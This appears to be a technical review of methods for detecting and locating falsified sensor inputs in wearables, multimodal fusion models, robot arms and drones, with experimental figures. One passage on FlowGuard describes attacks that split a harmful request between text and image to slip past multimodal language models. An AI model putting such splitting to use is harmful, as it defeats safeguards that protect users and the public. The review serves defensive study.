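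The safest conclusion is that the method flagged the attacked device in well over 90% of successful attacks. How useful this is depends on the method's precision.

### What does a precision of 0.72 mean?

Kurniawan and colleagues describe precision as a share of "sensors", but the detailed values fit a count over the 23 channels. This affects the scores because the chest device has only five channels. Assuming the method always flags the attacked device, the possible scores for a single window are:

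| Devices flagged | Ankle or wrist attacked | Chest attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked device only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chest as well | 0.64 | |
| One other nine-channel device as well | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.22 |

All of these values appear repeatedly in the published table. They also give a baseline, because a method that flagged all three devices every time would score 0.39 for attacks on the ankle or wrist and 0.22 for attacks on the chest. If the attacks are spread evenly over the devices, its average score is one third. The reported 0.72 is a little over halfway from that baseline to a perfect score.

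With attacks spread evenly in this way, the method would average 0.72 if it flagged the attacked device alone in about 58% of attacks and all three devices in the rest. It would also average 0.72 if it flagged the attacked device alone in about 49% of attacks and one other nine-channel device with it in the rest. Either way, an operator would get a single, correct suspect in roughly half of the attacks.

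Precision is higher in the detailed table. Its unweighted average is 0.86, with 0.90 for the ankle, 0.88 for the wrist and 0.77 for the chest, and it reaches 1.00 in 177 of the 265 combinations. By the same reasoning, 0.86 would mean a single, correct suspect in roughly three quarters of attacks. If some combinations had more attacks than others, that could explain the gap between 0.86 and 0.72 more easily than the gap in recall, because precision varies much more than recall across combinations.

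For ankle attacks that turn climbing stairs into walking, the values in the precision and recall tables, 0.21 and 1.00, cannot both be correct. A recall of 1.00 means the method always flags all nine ankle channels, so its precision would be at least 9/23, or 0.39, even if it flagged all 23 channels every time.

Recall can mislead when precision is low. When an attacker used the chest device to turn lying down into knee-bending, precision was 0.22, which means the method flagged all three devices. Kurniawan and colleagues note that it still found the attacked sensors and could prompt someone to check them. But when every device is flagged, the operator learns only that there was an attack, as with an ordinary alarm, and not where it came from.

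### When the attacked device escapes

The lowest recall, 0.79, was for attacks through the wrist that made standing look like sitting. Kurniawan and colleagues explain that the method fails when data from the remaining sensors does not distinguish the true activity from the false one. Without the wrist, the FRM gives high scores to both standing and sitting. Because the score for sitting hardly drops, the algorithm does not flag the wrist. The sigmoid output prevents false alarms when information is missing, but in this case it also hides the attack.

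The same explanation probably applies to wrist attacks that turned jogging into running, where recall was 0.82. It works less well for chest attacks that turned climbing stairs into sitting, where recall was 0.86, because those activities are very different and the ankle and wrist data should be enough to tell them apart.

*Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, a later paper by Kurniawan and colleagues, allows a partial check. They ran an FRM on clean data without one device and averaged the scores it gave to wrong activities. Without the wrist, data from people sitting scored 0.97 for standing, while data from people standing scored only 0.05 for sitting. This confirms that the pair is hard to separate, but in the opposite direction from the missed attacks. On those figures, the attack from standing to sitting should have been easy to trace to the wrist, and the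 attack from sitting to standing should have been missed. The 2023 results show the reverse, with a recall of 1.00 for sitting to standing.

The ankle results are also surprising. Without the ankle, walking data scored 0.91 for climbing stairs, so an ankle attack that turned walking into climbing should often escape detection, yet recall for it was 1.00. The most likely reason is that the two papers used separately trained models, which learned to resolve doubtful cases differently. If so, an operator has to list the blind spots of the FRM in use and cannot reuse a list from another FRM, even one with the same sensors, data and training settings.

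Kurniawan and colleagues suggest adding sensors until the system can distinguish every pair of activities with any one group missing. Lowering β would raise recall without new sensors, but the system would then raise alarms on more clean inputs and flag more devices that were not attacked.

### Related work since 2023

Comparing a model's outputs on different parts of its input can also help detect attacks on multimodal language models, which process text and images together. An attacker can split a harmful request between the text and the image so that neither looks dangerous alone. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) presents FlowGuard, which compares the model's predictions from the text alone, the image alone, and both together. With harmless inputs, the separate predictions are compatible and settle when the model combines them, while manipulated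 inputs disturb this pattern.

FlowGuard learned the pattern only from harmless inputs. It cut the success rate of unseen attacks from over 90% to under 15% and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 3%. It is designed to detect harmful inputs, so it does not need to identify whether the text or the image is responsible.

Research on the wearable data has meanwhile produced stronger attacks. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who controls a single sensor, such as the ankle accelerometer, instead of a whole device. Across all eight sensors and twelve target activities, the attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Accelerometers were the most vulnerable, with a success rate of nearly 100%, but even attacks on magnetometers succeeded at least 91% of the time.

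An FRM that leaves out whole devices might still detect such an attack, but it could not locate it precisely. If only the three accelerometer channels on the ankle are false and the algorithm flags all nine ankle channels, precision is 0.33 at best. The operator could list each sensor as a separate risk group, but an attacker who controlled the whole ankle device might then escape detection, because leaving out the accelerometer would leave false gyroscope and magnetometer readings in place. Since risk groups can overlap, the operator could list both the eight sensors and the three devices, but this would take twelve runs of the model per window instead of four. Each extra group would also add another chance of a false alarm.

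## Can a model learn to spot the sensor that disagrees with the rest?

The feature-removable model compares its own outputs with and without a device, and a fixed threshold determines which differences are suspicious. Another option is to train a network to compare the features of all the inputs at once and identify the one that does not fit. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, did this for systems with three modalities and measured how often the network picked the right one.

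### Two true inputs do not outvote a false one

The experiments covered three tasks. On EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of 39,596 first-person video clips, the model names the action from the video frames, the sound, and the optical flow, which is the apparent motion between frames. On KITTI, the model finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map, and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras. On CMU-MOSI, a collection of film reviews, the model judges from video, audio and text whether the speaker's opinion is positive.

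Each attack made small changes to a single modality. In the kitchen clips, no pixel value changed by more than 8 parts in 256, and in the film reviews, the text attack replaced one word per sentence. A standard fusion model named the right action in 30.2% of clean kitchen clips, but in 0.0% after an attack on any one of the three modalities.

Averaging the predictions of three separate models did no better. Averaging doesn't limit the size of any one model's score, so a single very large wrong score can outweigh two moderate correct ones.

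Yang and colleagues also optimised attacks on a single-modality model, using no information about the fusion or the other two inputs. When they fed the altered input to the fusion model, its accuracy fell to 0.4% or less. The attacker in the wearable experiments had to guess the unseen readings, but that attacker wanted the model to predict one particular wrong activity, whereas any wrong action was enough here.

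### The odd-one-out network

The defence leaves the existing feature extractors alone. These are the networks, one per modality, that turn each raw input into a list of features. Two new parts follow them:

1. An odd-one-out network o receives the features of all k modalities and outputs k+1 probabilities. The first k are the probabilities that each modality is the attacked one, and the last is the probability that none is.
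2. There are also k+1 small fusion networks. Network eᵢ merges every modality except i, and the last one merges them all.

The model then mixes the merged features, using the probabilities as weights:

z_output = Σ o(z)ᵢ eᵢ(z)

Suppose an attacker alters the video frames of a kitchen clip, and o outputs 0.90 for video, 0.04 for motion, 0.01 for sound and 0.05 for "none". The model takes 90% of its result from the branch that omits the frames. The other 10% comes from branches that include features from the altered frames, so the attack still partly affects the result when o's output is uncertain.

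This takes one run of the model, whereas leaving out each of three sensors in turn takes four. However, o has no output for the case where two sensors are attacked at once.

For each training example, the procedure makes k attacked copies, one per modality, and minimises

−log o(z)ₖ₊₁ − Σ log o(zᵢ\*, z₋ᵢ)ᵢ

zᵢ\* stands for the features of the attacked modality and z₋ᵢ for the true features of the others. The first term is large when o flags a clean input, and each of the others is large when o misses the attacked modality. A term is about 0.1 when o gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. The procedure adds the ordinary task loss on the same inputs, which trains the fusion branches. It generates attacks against the current defended model, so the attacks change as the defence improves.

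The model needs a separate extractor for each input, because mixing the inputs early lets the attacked one affect everything computed afterwards. Yang and colleagues showed this with sets of five video frames, one of them attacked. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 22.5% in a model that joined the frames at the start, but only from 73.5% to 67.0% in one that processed them separately. The wearable FRM, whose first layer adds up readings from all three devices, would have to be rebuilt with one extractor per device.

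### How often it picks the right input

The table gives the share of attacks for which o picked the attacked modality. Random guessing among the four possible answers would be right 25% of the time. The other columns give accuracy under attack, measured as the share of correct actions for EPIC-Kitchens, average precision on cars for KITTI, and the share of correct positive-or-negative judgements for MOSI. The "oracle" is a model that always leaves out the attacked modality.

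| Attacked input | Correctly identified | Standard model | Defended model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens: video frames | 73.4% | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| EPIC-Kitchens: motion | 88.6% | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens: sound | 84.7% | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| KITTI: camera image | 93.5% | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| KITTI: LiDAR depth | 98.2% | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| KITTI: stereo depth | 98.0% | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
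| MOSI: audio | 95.3% | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| MOSI: video | 91.2% | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| MOSI: text | 86.4% | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

On clean inputs, o correctly output "none" 96.2% of the time on KITTI and 94.8% on MOSI, but only 66.8% on EPIC-Kitchens, a false positive rate of 33%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how much the modalities overlap. On KITTI, any one modality is nearly enough. For cars, the camera image alone scores 92.9, LiDAR depth 87.0 and stereo depth 88.3, compared with 93.5 for all three. Any two therefore describe the scene almost completely, and the third can be checked against them. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy at naming actions is 19.0% with the best single modality and 30.2% with all three, so each adds much that the others lack. A microphone can pick up a running tap that the camera does not show, so the two can disagree even without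 an attack.

The same explanation mostly holds within each task. The oracle column shows how well the two remaining modalities do without the attacked one. In all three tasks, o did worst when the remaining pair was weakest, and on KITTI and MOSI the full ranking of o's results matches that of the remaining pairs. This comparison rests on only nine numbers, and replacing a word is a different sort of attack from altering pixels. Still, the pattern is a problem for defenders, because the input the system depends on most is also the one whose falsification is hardest to trace.

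The defended model comes within 1.7 to 5.5 points of the oracle. On EPIC-Kitchens, identification errors seem to account for nearly all of the gap. If the model matched the oracle whenever o was right and failed whenever o was wrong, its accuracy would be 0.734 × 21.9 = 16.1% for attacks on the frames, 21.1% for motion and 21.7% for sound. The measured accuracies are 16.8%, 22.1% and 22.1%.

Yang and colleagues also replaced o with a random network. Accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens fell back to 0.0%, and on KITTI the score for cars was below 18 whichever input they attacked. But on MOSI, the random network scored 74.5% under audio attacks, slightly better than the trained one, and was only three points worse under text attacks. Much of the robustness on MOSI must therefore come from training the fusion branches on attacked data, so good accuracy under attack doesn't by itself show that the model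 can identify the attacked input.

Even with a false positive rate of 33%, the defended model correctly named 31.4% of clean kitchen actions, slightly more than the standard model. Wrongly setting aside a modality does little harm to accuracy if the others are enough for that clip, and the weights reduce the error's effect. But false positives still mislead someone deciding which sensor to inspect.

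### Three modalities can be two sensors

The motion input in EPIC-Kitchens is computed from video, and KITTI's stereo depth map comes from cameras. Yang and colleagues altered each input separately as digital data, but an intruder who controlled the camera could change both the frames and the motion computed from them. EPIC-Kitchens therefore has only two risk groups, the camera and the microphone. If the false frames and false motion agreed, the true sound would be the input that disagreed with the rest.

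This does not undermine the comparison between tasks, but it means the identification rates are for modalities, not devices. A system with three physically separate sensors would be a fairer test.

### Disagreement, or traces of the attack?

These rates could mean that o compares the modalities, as intended, or that it has only learned to recognise the marks an attack leaves on the features of one modality. Training does not distinguish between the two, because every inconsistent input o receives has also been through the attack algorithm.

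The link with overlap suggests that o does compare the modalities, but another experiment makes this less certain. Yang and colleagues gave o the separate models' predictions, such as class scores or bounding boxes, instead of the features. Predictions still show whether the modalities disagree about the answer, but contain much less detail. Identification of attacks fell to 41–55% on EPIC-Kitchens and to 87–94% on KITTI. They suggest that the features contain useful context. That may be right, but features could also retain traces of the attack that predictions lose.

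Replacing the sound of one clip with the genuine sound of another could test this, because it creates disagreement without any optimised perturbation. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) uses such swaps to test models that take video, audio and text. It replaces any combination of the three with material about something else, which gives eight conditions, and measures how much accuracy drops. Yang and colleagues did not test o on swapped recordings. The result would matter for spoofing, because an attacker who plays a plausible recording to a sensor may leave few traces of the kind in o's training data.

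### What the attacks aimed at

Yang and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive, and the attacker did have full access to the defended model, including o. But the attacker maximised only the task loss, searching for the small change to one input that would most damage the final answer. The objective had no term for making o output "none" or pick another modality. The supplementary experiments tested attacks that altered features directly, targeted a chosen action or were transferred from simpler models. These attacks were also designed only to cause a wrong answer, and Yang and colleagues report accuracy under them but no identification rates.

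An attack on the task can benefit from misleading o. If the attacker alters the frames but o picks motion, most of the weight goes to the branch that omits motion, which combines the false frames with the true sound. That makes a wrong answer more likely. But the attack took only ten steps, each following the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. When o is nearly certain, small changes hardly alter the weights, so the gradient may be of little use for misleading o. An attack that directly rewarded a wrong identification might succeed more often.

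So the rates of 73% to 98% show how often o can trace a small digital change meant to spoil the answer. The rates are probably lower when an attacker tries to make an honest sensor look compromised, as in Xu and Li's attacks on the response, but these results don't cover that case. Tests with random faults resemble it even less. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a fusion network that learns to detect and correct a fault in a single modality, but it models the faults as random disturbances.

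### Checks that trust one side in advance

Many consistency checks compare only two sources, and a disagreement between them does not show which one is false. Some checks still flag one source as false because their designers decided beforehand to trust the other.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) applies this to robot arms. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and an attacker can disrupt it by putting a printed patch in the camera's view. Wang and colleagues examined patches that work across many tasks and found that they all distort how the model represents the robot. Some produce features resembling a second arm where the patch is, and others suppress the features of the real arm.

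The arm's joint sensors provide a separate record of its position. The check has three steps:

1. From the joint readings, the shape of the arm and the camera's known position, calculate which parts of the image the arm should occupy.
2. Score every part of the image by how much its features resemble the robot rather than the background, and convert the scores into weights πₖ that add up to 1.
3. Calculate D = √(Σ πₖdₖ²), where dₖ is the distance from part k to the nearest part that the arm should occupy.

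If 80% of the weight lies on the real arm and 20% on a phantom arm ten units away, D is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5. Without the phantom arm, D would be 0. A value of D above a threshold triggers the alarm.

Wang and colleagues report the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, where guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, this probability was between 0.974 and 0.999 for eight attacks on the model OpenVLA, and between 0.950 and 0.998 for four attacks on another model, π₀. The most informative attack added a realistic second arm to the image. On OpenVLA, five detectors that use only the image scored between 0.50 and 0.78 against it, while the comparison with the joint sensors scored 0.974. A second arm looks normal in a picture of a robot, and only the joint readings are inconsistent with it.

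After an alarm, the method also tries to locate the patch. It uses SmoothGrad, the attribution method from Tsunoda's digit experiment, to find the parts of the image that contribute most to D. It excludes the area where the arm should be, then masks the remaining parts, starting with the largest contributors, until D falls below the threshold or the method reaches a limit. A real robot arm told to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the patch and the defence, it succeeded in 16 of 20, and the check detected the attack every time.

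The method narrows an attack down to a region of the image, which is more specific than identifying a sensor, but it assumes that the camera is the sensor under attack. If an attacker falsified the joint readings instead, the calculated position would move away from the real arm. The method would then treat the real arm as a robot-like object in the wrong place and start masking it. A camera knocked out of position could cause the same error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check can also miss a patch that alters only how the model represents the object to be grasped.

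*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) makes a similar choice for cars that exchange messages by radio, checking the messages against each car's own sensors. This works against forged satellite signals, which leave LiDAR and radar returns intact, but an attacker who also manipulates the onboard sensors can make their readings match the messages. The proposed remedies are hardware that verifies each sensor's output before the check, or additional sensors that the same attack cannot reach.

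*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) estimates trust from the data instead of fixing it in advance. The method is for networks of agents that pool their sensor data, as in a smart city. It converts the data into small pieces of evidence about trust, updates its estimates with Bayes' rule as more evidence arrives, and gives less weight to agents with low trust when fusing the data. It also has to estimate each agent's field of view, because an agent that doesn't report a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry isn't contradicting the agents that can see the pedestrian. Hallyburton and Pajic tested the method in a driving simulator. It can identify an untrustworthy agent, which is useful when each agent is one risk group, but finding the false sensor on that agent is a further task.

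### Checks that only raise an alarm

A detector can use several modalities without comparing them. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that recognises objects from a colour image and a depth image. The model merges features from both images into a list of 100 numbers, R(x). For each class of object, the detector stores C, the average of these lists over the training data. It rejects an input if ‖R(x) − C‖, the distance from the average of the predicted class, exceeds a threshold set to reject 10% of clean inputs.

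The detector measures this distance after colour and depth are merged, so a large value doesn't show whether colour or depth caused it. An operator could only guess colour, because altering colour alone reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero about as easily as altering both, while altering depth alone took a larger change. The guess would be the same for every rejected input, since it is based only on which sensor is easier to attack.

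Comparing a colour-only prediction with a depth-only one would at least expose a conflict, but its usefulness again depends on overlap. Depth alone identified 82% of objects in one of the two datasets but only 40% in the other, which includes pairs such as balls and oranges that have almost the same shape. Colour and depth would therefore often disagree about genuine images in the second dataset.

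The detector is still useful for flagging attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested it against attacks designed to cause misclassification without being rejected, and accuracy fell more slowly with the detector than without it. Small patches were easier to detect than large ones because an image with a small patch tended to be far from every class, whereas a larger patch could move the image close to the average of a wrong class, where the detector accepted it.

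Other checks do compare sources, but they only detect a conflict and don't identify which source is false. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) builds one scene graph from the camera and another from the LiDAR, each listing the objects in the scene and the relations between them. In one case study, an attacker moves a pedestrian farther away in the LiDAR data while keeping the pedestrian in line with the camera image, much as in the frustum attack. The projected positions still match, but the relations between objects do not, so comparing relations can catch a forgery that comparing positions misses.

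*ActFovea* (2026) monitors robot models for mismatches between what the camera shows and how the robot moves. It looks for an inconsistency that visual, timing and action disturbances all produce, so this signal alone cannot show which one occurred. FlowGuard, from *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, separately measures how much the text and the image influence the prediction. These measures might hint at the source, but FlowGuard combines them into a single verdict of safe or unsafe.

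All of these comparisons depend on the false data conflicting with other data. *Cross-Modal Phantom* removes the conflict by making camera and LiDAR agree on a false object, which deceived the perception model 85.5% of the time in simulations on 400 KITTI scenes. A check between those two sensors would have to find some flaw in how their data match, and an odd-one-out network with a third, uncompromised sensor might well pick the third sensor by mistake.

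## Can physical models and hardware fingerprints show which sensor is lying?

Comparing a camera with a LiDAR can't expose a false object that both detect. But physics limits how a drone can move, whatever its sensors report, and each sensor's construction leaves small traces in its data. These limits and traces provide evidence about false readings even when the sensors agree.

### The residual test

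A residual is the difference between a sensor reading and the value that a model predicted for it. For a drone, the model comes from the laws of motion. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, use this equation for a quadcopter's vertical motion:

vertical acceleration = (thrust / mass) × cos(roll) × cos(pitch) − g

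Roll and pitch are the drone's sideways and forward tilt, and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s². A level drone that weighs 1.5 kg and produces 14.7 newtons of thrust has a vertical acceleration of 14.7/1.5 − 9.8 = 0, so if it is hovering, it should stay where it is. If the GPS altitude rises by 5 m in the next second, the residual, which is the difference between the measured and predicted altitude, is 5 m. A detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold.

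*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes such an attack, in which forged satellite signals make a drone register too high an altitude, so it descends. The detector catches the attack because the GPS values do not fit the control commands.

### Why fusion hides the source

A drone seldom acts on raw sensor readings. It usually runs an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the drone's state (such as its position, speed and tilt) from a motion model and then corrects the prediction with readings from all the sensors. This reduces noise but also spreads the effect of a false reading.

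Suppose an attacker uses sound to make the gyroscope report a roll of 30° while the drone is level. Because cos 30° is 0.87, the model predicts a vertical acceleration of about −1.3 m/s², which puts the drone 0.65 m lower after one second. The barometer, which measures altitude by air pressure, correctly reports no change. The residual appears in the altitude, so the barometer looks suspect even though the gyroscope is at fault.

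### How DeLorean traces the error back

Dash and colleagues built DeLorean to find the attacked sensors after an existing detector has raised an alarm. DeLorean starts from a map of which states each sensor supplies. The last column gives example thresholds for one of the test vehicles, a drone with a Pixhawk flight controller.

| Sensor | States it supplies | Example threshold δ |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Position and velocity | 3.4 m (position, x axis) |
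| Gyroscope | Roll, pitch, yaw and their rates of change | 12.2° (roll) |
| Accelerometer | Acceleration | 6.5 m/s² (x axis) |
| Barometer | Altitude | 0.2 m |
| Magnetometer | Magnetic field | 0.6 gauss (x axis) |

For each state, DeLorean measures two changes over four successive time steps:

- the earlier error, |state at t−2 − state at t−3|
- the later error, |state at t − state at t−1|

The threshold for each state comes from flights without attacks:

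δ = median(e) + k × standard deviation(e)

Here, e is the change from one step to the next. Dash and colleagues set k to 3 after recording 15 to 25 missions per vehicle, then checked the thresholds on another 15. For example, a median change in roll of 0.5° with a standard deviation of 3.9° would give the 12.2° threshold in the table.

DeLorean then uses the errors in a factor graph, a diagram of variables joined by functions whose product gives a probability. For each state, the function equals 1 if both errors exceed the threshold δ and the state is malicious, and 0 otherwise. If the probability that a state is malicious exceeds 0.5, DeLorean flags the sensor that supplies that state. Since each function can only be 0 or 1, DeLorean flags the sensor exactly when both errors exceed δ.

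Dash and colleagues considered learning the probabilities from recorded attacks instead, but rejected this because an error missing from the recordings would get a probability of zero. The method would then classify the sensor as not under attack.

### A gyroscope attack, step by step

Suppose the Pixhawk drone's roll estimate is 1°, 20°, 4° and 25° at four successive steps. The error is 19° between the first two steps and 21° between the last two. Both exceed the 12.2° threshold, so DeLorean labels the roll state malicious and flags the gyroscope. The GPS position changes by 0.3 m and then 0.4 m, well below its 3.4 m threshold, and the other sensors also stay below theirs.

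DeLorean now disconnects the gyroscope from the control loop. It takes the last trusted roll, pitch and yaw from memory and updates them with the motion model and the recorded control commands. The other states still come from live sensors.

Requiring two large errors prevents a single jolt, such as a change of flight mode, from getting a sensor flagged. But the rule can also miss an attacker who adds 19° once and holds it there. The estimates might then be 1°, 20°, 20° and 21°. The errors are 19° and 1°, so the rule as written doesn't flag the gyroscope. Dash and colleagues varied the size of their false offsets, which produces repeated jumps.

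An honest sensor can also exceed its threshold. If the autopilot reacts violently to a false roll, the accelerometer will correctly record violent motion.

### How often DeLorean finds the right sensors

The tests covered three real drones, a real ground rover, and a simulated drone and rover. DeLorean identified the attacked sensors 96% of the time and made a false diagnosis in 5% of missions without an attack.

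For comparison, Dash and colleagues adapted a plain Kalman filter and two existing attack detectors, Savior and PID-Piper. Each flagged a sensor as soon as the residual in one of its states exceeded a threshold. The table gives the share of simulated attacks in which each method identified the attacked sensors.

| Method | One sensor type attacked | Two types | Three types | Four types | No attack (false diagnoses) |
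|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLorean | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Kalman filter | 75% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 20% |
| Savior | 65% | 55% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| PID-Piper | 65% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 15% |

The last column comes from 20 missions per method in a simulated wind of 15 km/h, so DeLorean's 5% is one mission. The baselines relied on the same residuals that had caused the false alarms, while DeLorean ran a separate check that rejected most of those alarms. However, Savior and PID-Piper were designed to raise alarms, and a method built to identify sensors from residuals might have done better.

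On the real vehicles, DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors every time when the attack affected one or two types of sensor, and 80–100% of the time when it affected three or four.

These rates are for sensor types. Some of the drones carry three gyroscopes, and an attack on "the gyroscope" falsified all three, so each type was in effect one risk group. The tests do not cover an attacker who reaches only one of the three, which would be a different problem. Dash and colleagues counted false diagnoses only in missions without attacks, so they give no figure for precision. They added the false offsets in software because they lacked the equipment for physical attacks.

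### What a correct diagnosis is worth in the air

The alternative to diagnosis is worst-case recovery, which disconnects every sensor after an alarm and steers using the motion model, starting from the last trusted state. Dash and colleagues compared the two in simulation. They counted a mission as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling, and they measured delay as a percentage of the normal mission time.

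| Sensor types attacked | Worst-case: success | Worst-case: delay | DeLorean: success | DeLorean: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 14.5% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 84% | 14.7% | 100% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 84% | 14.5% | 100% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 82% | 12.4% | 88% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 82% | 12.6% | 82% | 12.6% |

With all five sensor types under attack, the results are identical because DeLorean has no unaffected sensor left to use. The advantage is greatest when most sensors are not under attack. DeLorean succeeded in every mission with three sensor types attacked, although it correctly identified the attacked sensors in only 90% of such attacks in the diagnosis tests. This suggests that a wrong diagnosis does not always ruin the mission.

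In a real flight, the Pixhawk drone was supposed to climb to 10 m during takeoff while its GPS and accelerometer were under attack. Under worst-case recovery, with no live altitude reading, it climbed to 18 m, and during a second attack it landed 15 m from its destination. In a similar mission with DeLorean, it stayed within 1.5 m of its path during the first attack and landed in the right place. Across all the tests, DeLorean recovered the vehicle in 93% of cases.

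*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* likewise found that the drone recovered better when it used the uncompromised sensors, landing in the middle of its target area. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) feeds Kalman-filter residuals to a neural network, which classifies the attack. The system then switches off the GPS and relies on the camera and motion sensors until the GPS is secure again. The paper treats those sensors as safer because they sit inside the drone, but sound can reach an accelerometer through a casing, as the Fitbit attack showed. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) does not assume in advance that any particular sensor is trustworthy, and aims to keep the flight safe whichever one the attacker chooses.

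### Why a slow bias is harder

A sudden 20 m offset in the GPS position immediately conflicts with the motion model. But if the offset grows by a few centimetres at a time, the Kalman filter incorporates each small error into its estimate, and the next prediction starts from the wrong position. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual detectors can therefore fail to raise an alarm until the accumulated drift is large.

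A common remedy is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up the amounts by which successive residuals exceed a normal allowance. If the allowance is 0.2 m and the residual is 0.3 m at every step, no single residual looks alarming, but the sum grows by 0.1 m per step and passes 5 m after about 50 steps.

Those steps take time, and meanwhile the system may store false states as trusted ones. DeLorean therefore records its states in successive windows. After an alarm, it discards the current window and recovers from the previous one. To choose the window length, Dash and colleagues measured how long a small, persistent bias could go undetected. When they biased all the sensors, the detector detected the bias within 3.3 seconds, but a bias in the GPS alone went undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. They set the windows to 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.

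A gradually increasing bias still went undetected for longer than one window. It moved a simulated drone 3.28 m off course and corrupted the stored states before the detector flagged it, but the drone recovered because the corruption was small.

Successful recovery doesn't mean that DeLorean found the right sensor. Its diagnosis rule flags large changes between steps, and a drift of a few centimetres is far below the 3.4 m threshold for position. The cumulative sum can detect such an attack even when the diagnosis flags no sensor. Dash and colleagues report how well the vehicles recovered from slow attacks, but not how often DeLorean identified the sensor.

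### Nudging the system to settle a doubt

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) tests a more recent method that keeps a running probability for each sensor instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The test uses a simulated cart that balances a pole. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and speed, a camera measures the cart's position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measures the cart's acceleration and how fast the pole turns.

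A graph shows which sensors feed each estimate. The position estimate combines the encoder and the camera, and the speed estimate combines the encoder and the motion sensor. Alerts on both estimates therefore suggest an attack on the encoder, but simultaneous attacks on the camera and the motion sensor could also cause them. The method weighs these explanations with Bayes' rule, using the detector's rates of false alerts and missed attacks.

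When a sensor's status remains uncertain, the method can run an experiment. It estimates the state once with the suspect sensor and once without it, then looks for a push on the cart that would make the two predictions differ as much as possible. If the covariances (the filter's estimates of its own uncertainty) are similar, this means maximising the size of

difference = F + G × u

where u is the push, F is the difference that would exist without it, and G measures how differently the push would affect the two estimated states. The next readings then show which prediction was better. The push must also keep the system safe under both estimates. If a push has the same effect in every state, G is zero and the experiment reveals nothing.

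Probing helped when attacks overlapped. Andersson and Dán falsified the encoder from 3 to 6 seconds into the run and the motion sensor from 4 to 7 seconds. After the encoder attack ended, a version of the method that never probes kept treating the encoder as suspect, because the attack on the motion sensor was still corrupting the speed estimate that the two sensors share. The probing version cleared the encoder sooner.

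In the longer attacks, all five comparison methods dropped the pole every time. Much like worst-case recovery, one of them ignored every sensor after an alarm, and it failed even though Andersson and Dán told it when the attack had ended. Both versions of the new method failed far less often. But a cart with three sensors is much simpler than a drone, and Andersson and Dán have not tested the method on a real vehicle.

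### Readings that look normal by themselves

Two sensors can also be checked against each other without a full motion model if their readings are physically related. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, 2020) used this to protect the gyroscope and magnetometer in a phone. If the gyroscope in a phone lying flat measures a turn of 30° a second, the compass heading from the magnetometer should change by 30° in one second. If the heading doesn't change, one of the two sensors is wrong.

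They also trained a detector to recognise abnormal data from a single sensor. It can catch an attack that fills the readings with noise, but not one that replays a genuine recording, because nothing in the recording is abnormal. Comparing the two sensors can catch the replay as long as the attacker does not control both. Like other two-sensor checks, this comparison does not show which sensor is false, although an alarm from a single-sensor detector could.

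### The noise fingerprint of a sensor

Small manufacturing flaws give each sensor its own pattern of noise, even among sensors of the same model. An operator who knows that pattern can check whether data came from the expected device. This check can implicate a sensor without using data from the others.

Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017), in *NoiSense*, tested this on 44 sensors, some in working water-treatment and water-distribution testbeds and some on a laboratory bench. The method has three steps:

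1. Record the sensor while the quantity it measures is steady, such as the water level in a tank with no flow in or out. The remaining fluctuations are mostly noise.
2. Divide the data into stretches of 120 readings, one a second, and describe each stretch with eight statistics, such as its spread, its asymmetry and the balance of its frequencies.
3. Train a classifier to match these statistics to a particular sensor.

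Accuracy ranged from 90% for three ultrasonic level sensors to 97% or more for several other types. The printed formula would overstate accuracy because it also counts correct rejections. With 20 sensors, a classifier that was wrong every time would still score 90%. But the per-sensor results for the 20 small ultrasonic sensors show that the classifier matched about 97% of the stretches of data to the right device on average, and 86% for the worst sensor.

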